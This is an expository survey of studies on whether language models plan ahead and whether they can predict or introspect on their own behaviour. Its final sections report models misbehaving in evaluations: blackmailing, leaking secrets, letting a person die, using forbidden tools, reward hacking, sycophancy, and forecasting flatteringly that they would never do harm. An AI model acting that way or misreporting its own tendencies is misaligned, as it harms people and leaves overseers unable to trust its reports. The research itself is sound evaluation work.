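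The researchers then injected the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70 percent of the time. The planned word also affected the words before it. For example, the "rabbit" features made the model more likely to choose "like", which sets up the comparison. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their method missed some of these features or the model doesn't always plan.

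Smaller models may write couplets differently. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but the features for "habit" had no effect until the last word. Nainani and colleagues call this improvisation. The same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list by the second item in each entry, which in Python requires the index 1. Just before writing a comma, it already encoded the "1" that would come several tokens later. When the researchers suppressed the feature for "1", the model closed the bracket instead and the program failed its tests.

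In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied how planning changes with size in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They distinguish two parts of planning. In forward planning, the model has a representation of a later word that causes it to produce that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to choose earlier words that lead up to it.

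In Hanna and Ameisen's simplest task, models completed sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The answer is "an accountant", and a model has to anticipate that noun to choose "an" over "a". Only the largest model chose "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that called for it, and the two smallest always chose "a". Suppressing the features for the planned noun made the models worse at choosing "an". Making those features five times as strong corrected many of the mistakes, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The features' effect on "an" became much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen held all the other features fixed, so most of it must pass through intermediate steps rather than come from a direct association between "accountant" and "an".

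Couplets gave a different result. The largest model completed about 60 percent of them with a true rhyme. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those from another couplet, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. They also tested for backward planning, in which a planned rhyme shapes the words before it. They removed the last word from second lines written with and without the swap, then had the model finish both while they steered it towards the new rhyme. It produced that rhyme about equally often for both, so the earlier words hadn't made the new rhyme more likely. These models mostly began the second line without much of a plan and took the rhyme sound from the first line when they neared the end of the second.

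In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and concluded that even the smallest plan both forward and backward. They averaged a model's activations over many first lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference to the activations at the end of a new line. This changed the rhyme in every model. They then removed the last word from each second line and asked the model to complete it without seeing the first line. The model chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, and about as often for lines written with the altered activations as for the others.

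Maar and colleagues' test for backward planning seems better. Hanna and Ameisen were still steering the model when they tested it, which could have hidden any help from the earlier words in the line. Maar and colleagues removed both the first line and the steering, so only those words could help. But their test doesn't show how early the preparation began. A line that ends with "bathed in golden" makes "light" likely even if the model started preparing for it only two or three words earlier. In one Gemma model, Maar and colleagues traced most of the steering effect to two components that copy information from the first line, and these mattered mainly near the end of the second. Hanna and Ameisen also found that their larger models sometimes prepared short phrases such as "in the night". The two teams may therefore disagree more about whether to call this planning than about what the models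 do.

### Where the rhyme is stored

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) examines whether models use the information that probes find. Ma and Rui tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, probes predicted the coming rhyme much better from the line break than from the first word of the second line, with a gap of 38 percentage points in Gemma-3-27B.

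The researchers then copied activations from one run of a model into another. If the first line ends in "fright", for example, they might insert activations from a run where it ends in "fear" and see whether the second line now rhymes with "fear". Copying the activations at the line break worked 63 percent of the time in the best layer of Gemma-3-27B and had almost no effect in any other model. In most of the others, they had to copy them at the last word of the first line, which worked up to 74 percent of the time in Qwen3-32B and 86 percent in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. These figures come from only five pairs of lines, though a larger steering experiment on the three biggest models showed the same pattern.

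This result weakens part of the case for planning in small models. A model could rhyme without planning by attending back to "fright", the last word of the first line, only when it needs the rhyme. Changing the activations at "fright" would still change the rhyme. Steering at the last word is therefore weaker evidence of planning than steering at the line break. The former worked in all of Maar and colleagues' models, while the latter had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

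Ma and Rui traced the effect in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads, components that carry information from one token to another. Copying what these heads passed from the last word to the line break changed the rhyme 57 percent of the time, almost as often as copying everything at the line break. Size alone doesn't explain why this model differs, since the largest Llama model is more than twice as big. Ma and Rui leave open whether the model normally uses the rhyme information at the line break, or whether that information has an effect only when a researcher inserts it.

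### When does a readable future count as a plan?

*ParaScopes* (2025) proposes that a model plans at a given scale, such as a paragraph, if one can decode information about text at that scale from its activations before the model generates the text. By this definition, it reports limited planning in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, whose activations contained about as much information as five or more tokens of the upcoming text. The definition is easy to test and requires no assumptions about how the model works.

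Hanna and Ameisen argue that a probe's ability to predict a model's future outputs is not enough to show planning. A model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on only has to add two each time, yet a probe could probably predict many of its future outputs. In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of "Austin" may form at the word "Texas" and cause the model to produce "Austin" later. But the model would have said "is" anyway, so they don't count this as backward planning.

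The same objection applies to *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (Yan, Zhu and Sanborn, 2026). In that study, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 7 billion each wrote lists of 60 random guesses at people's heights. The models' activations predicted the next few numbers fairly well and later ones much less well. But predictions eight tokens ahead improved greatly further into a list, eventually accounting for nearly 80 percent of the variation between lists for Llama and close to 100 percent for Qwen.

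Yan and colleagues' explanation is that a prompt written by a person leaves the continuation uncertain, so the model's early plan shifts, then settles as the model's own output fills the context. However, they used a kind of probe but no interventions, and the models always output the most likely token. If the lists became repetitive, later numbers would be easier to predict with no more planning than counting by twos requires.

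In a second experiment, the models continued a list of 64 numbers drawn around a known average. When the average was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9 after one of these lists and 9.4 after a list it had written itself. This fits the explanation, but for Qwen the difference between the two conditions wasn't statistically significant at any of the seven averages tested.

Decoding can also pick up things the model will never do. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) finds that models keep information about correct continuations they don't use, and that how far ahead they plan depends on the task. Claude encoded "habit" as well as "rabbit". In the Sokoban network, two equally good routes can both be active at first, until the slightly stronger one suppresses the other. A probe that reads the activations too early may therefore find a route that is later suppressed.

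An outsider can forecast what a model will do if its future actions can be decoded from its internal states. But an agent that plans must take its later actions into account when choosing earlier ones, and only interventions can show that a network does this.

### Is an encoded plan a self-model?

If a self-model is anything an agent can use to answer questions about itself, part of the Sokoban network's plan qualifies. The arrows for the agent's approach show which squares the agent will step on, and the network uses them to choose its moves. They form a partial self-model because they give the directions of the agent's moves but not their times. The next section discusses whether language models can also put such plans into words.

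The arrows for the boxes are harder to classify, because they depend on what the agent will do but describe the boxes. Bush and colleagues found fewer mistakes in these arrows than in those for the agent, and suspect that the network plans the boxes' routes first and adds the agent's moves where needed. When they showed the network levels with no agent on the board, it still formed routes from boxes to targets, though in some cases it later lost the plan for reasons nobody has explained. So the network can represent what should happen to the boxes without representing anything that will push them.

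The language models' plans don't seem to include the model either. The "green" feature that the Anthropic researchers injected also responds when the model reads the word "green" in ordinary text. Hanna and Ameisen likewise found that their planning features represent the planned word whether or not the model is planning. Such a feature doesn't mark the word as one that the model itself will produce. It is part of a plan because of where it is active and what it causes. Encoding the next rhyme could also help a model predict someone else's poem, and these experiments don't show whether it would use the same representation for that as for its own poem.

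The Sokoban plan leaves out whose plan it is, which doesn't matter with only one agent but can matter a great deal in the warehouse. Suppose the robot's memory contains the entry "charger 2, reserved from three o'clock" but not who reserved it. The robot should go to charger 2 if it made the reservation and look elsewhere if another robot did. To choose correctly, it needs the entry to include the number of the robot that made the reservation, and it needs to know its own number. One could test whether a network makes this distinction by using Sokoban levels with two identical agents, only one of which the network controls.

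## How well can language models predict what they will do?

Language models can learn to predict the short answers they would give, and in the best-known experiment they did this better than other models trained on the same examples. They are much worse at predicting how often they would behave a certain way across many situations. On that task, their forecasts about AI systems in general have been at least as accurate as their forecasts about themselves.

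A model can encode a word it is about to produce and still be unable to answer a question about that word, so researchers test self-prediction separately. They describe a situation to a model and ask what it would do. They then put the model in that situation in a new conversation, which does not include the earlier exchange, and compare its behaviour with its answer.

### Three routes to a right answer

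Suppose an engineer asks the warehouse robot which charger it would use if aisle 6 were closed. The robot could arrive at the right answer in at least three ways:

- General knowledge: robots of this kind usually go to the nearest charger they can reach, which would be charger 2.
- A stored fact: the robot's memory contains the entry "I prefer charger 2".
- Simulation: the robot runs its charger-choosing routine on a map with aisle 6 closed, and the routine returns charger 2.

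We can't tell from a correct answer whether the robot used general knowledge about robots, a stored fact about its own habits, or a simulation, but these methods fail in different cases. General knowledge is misleading if the robot is unusual. A stored fact goes out of date when an update changes the robot's habits. Simulation becomes impractical if the choice depends on a whole afternoon of deliveries.

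### Privileged access

An agent has privileged access if it has information about itself that an outside observer with the same behavioural data lacks. A robot that can only repeat what is in its log doesn't have privileged access, because an engineer can read the log too.

Some apparent self-knowledge does not require privileged access. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. In 2025 Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan reported that a model could correctly identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up study which found that the model based its answer on the style of its text. The model generally reported a high temperature after being asked to write a "crazy" sentence and a low temperature after being asked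 for a "factual" one, whatever the real setting was. A different model that read the same text judged the temperature just as well.

A test of privileged access therefore needs a second model with the same behavioural data. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *Looking Inward*. They showed a model a prompt, such as a sentence to complete, and asked for one property of the output it would give, such as the second character. They also asked whether a number would be even and whether a choice would favour wealth. If they had asked for the whole output, the model could have ignored the question and just completed the sentence. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

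Before training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of prompt. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 32.6 to 49.4 percent. They also trained models on another model's behaviour, using the same number and mix of examples.

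| Model whose behaviour was predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o was the stronger model overall, so ability alone can't explain why Llama predicted itself better than GPT-4o predicted it. More data wouldn't have helped GPT-4o much, since its accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 percent after 10,000 examples. For GPT-3.5, an older model, the advantage of predicting itself was less than one percentage point.

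The self-trained models also gave more accurate probabilities. If a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60 percent of the time, "bear" 30 percent and "bat" 10 percent, it should predict a 70 percent chance that the second letter of its answer is "a". Training Llama on its own behaviour cut its average error on such questions from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points, even though the training examples contained only its most likely answers.

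These results could still come from facts stored during training. To check, Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also changed GPT-4o's behaviour on other prompts. They gave it no new examples of self-prediction. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 percent. Predictions from stored facts would have matched the old behaviour more often, so this is evidence of simulation.

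Binder and colleagues suggest how simulation could work inside one pass through the network. If a model is asked for the second letter of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount", its earlier layers might arrive at "Fuji" and later layers would then extract the "u". They did not look inside the models to confirm this, but it would explain why the models couldn't predict the length of a response, the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of a story's main character. Writing a review takes hundreds of passes, and the model had to make its prediction before any of them.

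The advantage of self-prediction also disappeared when models were asked whether they would change an answer if the user doubted it, a test of sycophancy. Llama predicted whether it would change its own answer with 74.5 percent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted whether Llama would do so with 76.5 percent accuracy.

### Near-copies

GPT-4o may have predicted Llama badly because the two models are so different. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) therefore compared models with near-copies of themselves. They tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, some of which differed only in the random seed used in training.

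The researchers used pairs of sentences, S₁ and S₂, that differed in a small detail that made one of them ungrammatical. They measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two sentences:

direct preference = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂).

The other measure was the model's answer when asked which sentence was better English. If models had privileged access to their own probabilities, a model's answers should match its own direct preferences better than those of a near-copy, but they did not. A model's answers matched the preferences of similar models somewhat better than those of dissimilar ones, with no further advantage for the model itself. Even within one model, the correlation between the two measures never exceeded 0.25, where 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly and 0 means that they are unrelated. An experiment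 on choosing the next word gave the same result.

These models had no training in self-prediction, and Binder and colleagues' models also did badly before that training. The questions were also about English rather than about the model. A model could correctly answer that a sentence is ungrammatical even if it gives the sentence a fairly high probability. So the experiment shows that such answers are a poor guide to a model's own probabilities, but it is weaker evidence about what a model can predict when asked about itself.

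Lindsey (2026) tries to reconcile the two studies in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. On this view, models predict themselves better than they predict other models because each has privileged access to its own learned abstractions, but they needn't be explicitly aware of how they process information. This seems right, and it explains why a near-copy of a model could predict it as well as the model predicts itself. If a robot predicts its choice by running its own routine, a second robot with almost the same routine can run its version and get almost the same answer.

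### Noticing one's own states

Lindsey uses a stricter standard for introspective awareness. A model's description of an internal state must be accurate and must depend on that state. The model must not infer the state by reading its own output, and it must internally represent that it is in the state.

To test for this, Lindsey added the activation pattern for a concept, such as "constellations", to a Claude model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

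Lindsey also tested how a model judges what it had meant to say. Lindsey replaced the model's reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", then asked whether it had intended that word. The model usually called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the activation pattern for "bread" before the reply, the model more often accepted the word as intended. Injecting the pattern after the reply didn't have this effect. The model's judgement of its own intention therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, so changing them could mislead it.

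Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that a model shows awareness of its own states when it notices a concept injected into its activations, because it may only detect that something is unusual. They added trials that used a prompt instead of an injection to push a model towards a concept. Four open models often reported these as injections too, even when the instructions explained the difference. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used.

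Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which a model learns from examples to predict a label that researchers have calculated from its activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models, so the task didn't require privileged access. When Singh's team removed the connection between the labels and the meaning of the sentences, Llama-3.1-8B did little better than it would have by always guessing the more common label.

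Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation would count as privileged access, but they do not consider it introspection in their sense, because a model can simulate its answer without representing anything about its own processing. This distinction matters less for planning, because a robot can forecast which charger it will choose by running its selection routine on tomorrow's map, whether or not it represents that routine as its own.

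### Reports of learned dispositions

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to have certain tendencies and then asked the models about them. According to Lindsey, models that had learned to make risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking. Models trained to write insecure code could also state that their code was insecure. Song and colleagues suggest that general knowledge may explain the result about code, because the models' training text may already associate unsafe code with people admitting to writing it.

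Dillon Plunkett and colleagues ruled out this kind of explanation in 2025 by giving models random preferences. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models. A model makes choices on behalf of 100 fictional characters, such as which hotel Prometheus would prefer. Each character has a secret weight from −100 to 100 for each of five attributes, and the value of an option is

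value = sum of weight × (amount − minimum) / (maximum − minimum).

For example, suppose Prometheus gives guest rating a weight of 100 and distance a weight of −50. Ratings run from 1 to 5 and distances from 0 to 10 miles, and both are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 before being weighted. Ignoring the other attributes, a hotel rated 4 that is 2 miles away scores 75 − 10 = 65, and a hotel rated 3 in the centre scores 50. The training examples show that Prometheus chooses the first hotel, but they don't include the weights. After training, in separate conversations, the researchers infer the weights from the model's choices and ask the model to state them.

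Models of every size learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, came to describe its choices accurately, and only late in training. At an early checkpoint, its choices already correlated with the secret weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. By a later checkpoint, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had not been trained on reports.

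Stored facts about the model could explain both Betley's and Plunkett's results. Training a model to take risks may also store a fact like "I take risks" in its weights, which the model could repeat without using the process that produces its choices. If the trained preferences are random, the model can't infer them from general knowledge, but it could still have stored facts about them. Singh and colleagues point out that Plunkett's team acknowledged this possibility.

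Atkinson and colleagues examined the models' internals to see whether choices and reports have a common cause. They trained 32 pairs of adapters (small add-on networks), each pair for one new character. Both adapters in a pair led to good choices, but only one led to accurate reports. For each adapter, they scored how much every part contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two sets of scores were more alike in the models that reported accurately, with an average similarity of 0.34, compared with 0.08 in the others.

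They then switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. In the accurate models, they needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of an adapter's effect. This is good evidence that the models' choices and reports drew on the same stored preferences, and that the reports weren't just separate facts that happened to be true. It doesn't show that the models ran through any choices before reporting. The two groups' scores overlap, so the method can't reliably classify a single model.

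Where a model stores its preferences seems to affect how well it can report them. The later, accurate version of the large model stored information about its preferences five or six layers earlier than the inaccurate version did. A model with 14 billion parameters couldn't describe its preferences when the researchers trained all 40 of its layers, but its reports were much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the information has to be available before the layers that put it into words.

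### Tendencies across many situations

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether models could forecast tendencies much more complex than a preference between hotels, such as lying or giving in under pressure. The nine evaluations covered demographic bias, factual knowledge, sycophancy, reward hacking (choosing a wrong answer because it earns more points), lying under pressure and four measures of agents' behaviour. Each evaluation has many conditions. For sycophancy, each condition is a school or university subject, and the researchers measured how often the model dropped a correct answer in that subject when the user disagreed.

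They tested six smaller models (Llama-3.3-70B, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 nano and Qwen3.7-Plus). They also tested three larger ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), each with and without reasoning. They compared 15 ways of forecasting the rates and scored each by its correlation with the measured rates. Forecasting the same rate for every condition scored 0.

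| Information given | The model, about itself | The model, about AI agents in general | Other models, about themselves | An outside analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 | – |
| The model's record in other conditions | 0.19 | – | – | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 | – |

The analyst was always Claude Sonnet 4, an older model. More information helped, but asking the model about itself didn't. When the models saw the exact questions, their self-forecasts correlated at 0.27 with their own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour.

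The self-forecasts were also too flattering. When the behaviour was harmful, models predicted a rate 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. They often answered questions about their own behaviour by stating a policy, such as "I would not", and predicting exactly 0 percent. They estimated a frequency more often when asked about a typical assistant. Liu and Price's guest similarly answers the question of whether she expects to order toast by deciding whether to have it.

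Blandfort and Pawar also tried two kinds of forecast that required no self-description. In proxy-scenario sampling, another model wrote new scenarios from the description of each condition, and the researchers ran the tested model in them and counted what it did. This method required the most compute, and its average correlation was only 0.14. The other forecast used the average behaviour of the other models and did much better, with a correlation of 0.53, without querying the tested model.

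A self-forecast can beat that average only if the models differ. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the reliable variation in each evaluation is specific to one model as

1 − (r / c)²,

where r is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average of the others, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is about 0.56. It was only about 0.04 for factual knowledge, because the models found the same subjects hard, so there was little for self-knowledge to add. For breaking company policy in an agent task it was about 0.97, but self-forecasts did badly there too.

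The larger models did not predict their own behavior significantly better than the smaller models did, though the data don't rule out a small improvement. The larger models seem to have gained only general knowledge of how AI assistants behave.

One comparison gave weak evidence of simulation. Researchers showed models the exact factual questions and asked how well other named models, as well as the forecaster itself, would do on them. A model's forecasts about other models matched its own results (0.28) better than theirs (0.21). Reading a question seems to start the model's own way of answering it, even when it is asked to predict another model's performance.

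### Training a model on its own record

Blandfort and Pawar then trained each of four models on measurements of its own behaviour. All four became better at predicting a bias in how they answer yes-or-no questions, but the training also changed the bias, most of all in Llama-3.3-70B. A model can therefore learn to describe how it behaved before the training. This is the fixed-point problem again, because the record of a model's behaviour must match how the model behaves after learning that record.

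The improvement was also narrow. Blandfort and Pawar repeated Binder's kind of training with 30,000 examples, and Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy at predicting properties of its next response rose from 45.8 to 73.6 percent. But the correlation between its forecasts of its own tendencies and its actual behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Qwen3-30B's accuracy rose from 34.2 to 70.2 percent, and its correlation only from 0.13 to 0.20.

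Blandfort and Pawar offer a possible explanation. A model computes its next response when it answers, so training only has to teach it to report that result. But no single pass through the network represents how often the model gives in across a thousand conversations. To predict that rate, the model would have to simulate many of the conversations or rely on a stored figure, which wouldn't help with a tendency it doesn't cover. The explanation fits the results, but the researchers didn't test it by examining the models' activations.

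### Agents on long tasks

Forecasts matter most when an agent acts for a long time without supervision, which is also when simulation is hardest. In one of Blandfort and Pawar's evaluations, the model works as an airline's customer service agent under a policy of about 1,300 words, and customers keep pressing it to make changes that the policy forbids. A conversation can take 40 steps. When models were given a description of the situation, their forecasts of how often they would break the policy had a correlation of 0.01 with what they did. The correlation was 0.11 when they were also given the start of the task. These figures are rough because each model had only seven test conditions. The models also had to make their forecasts without the customer's later messages.

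In one set of agent tasks, a model under threat could blackmail someone, leak secrets or let a person die. Proxy-scenario sampling predicted the models' behaviour in these tasks much better than their self-forecasts did, with a correlation of 0.56 against 0.19. Surprisingly, the correlation fell to 0.27 when the program that wrote the proxy scenarios could see the real ones. The program then copied their format, a long series of emails, but rarely recreated the pressure that had led models to misbehave. When it had only a description to work from, it wrote scenarios that presented the decision directly.

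In PropensityBench, a set of tasks that tempt an agent to use a forbidden tool, every model forecast that it would never use the tool. GPT-5.5's forecast was correct in all ten test conditions, but the models whose behaviour varied between conditions used the tool about 42 percent of the time on average. Because every model made the same forecast, nobody could have used the forecasts to tell GPT-5.5 apart from these models.
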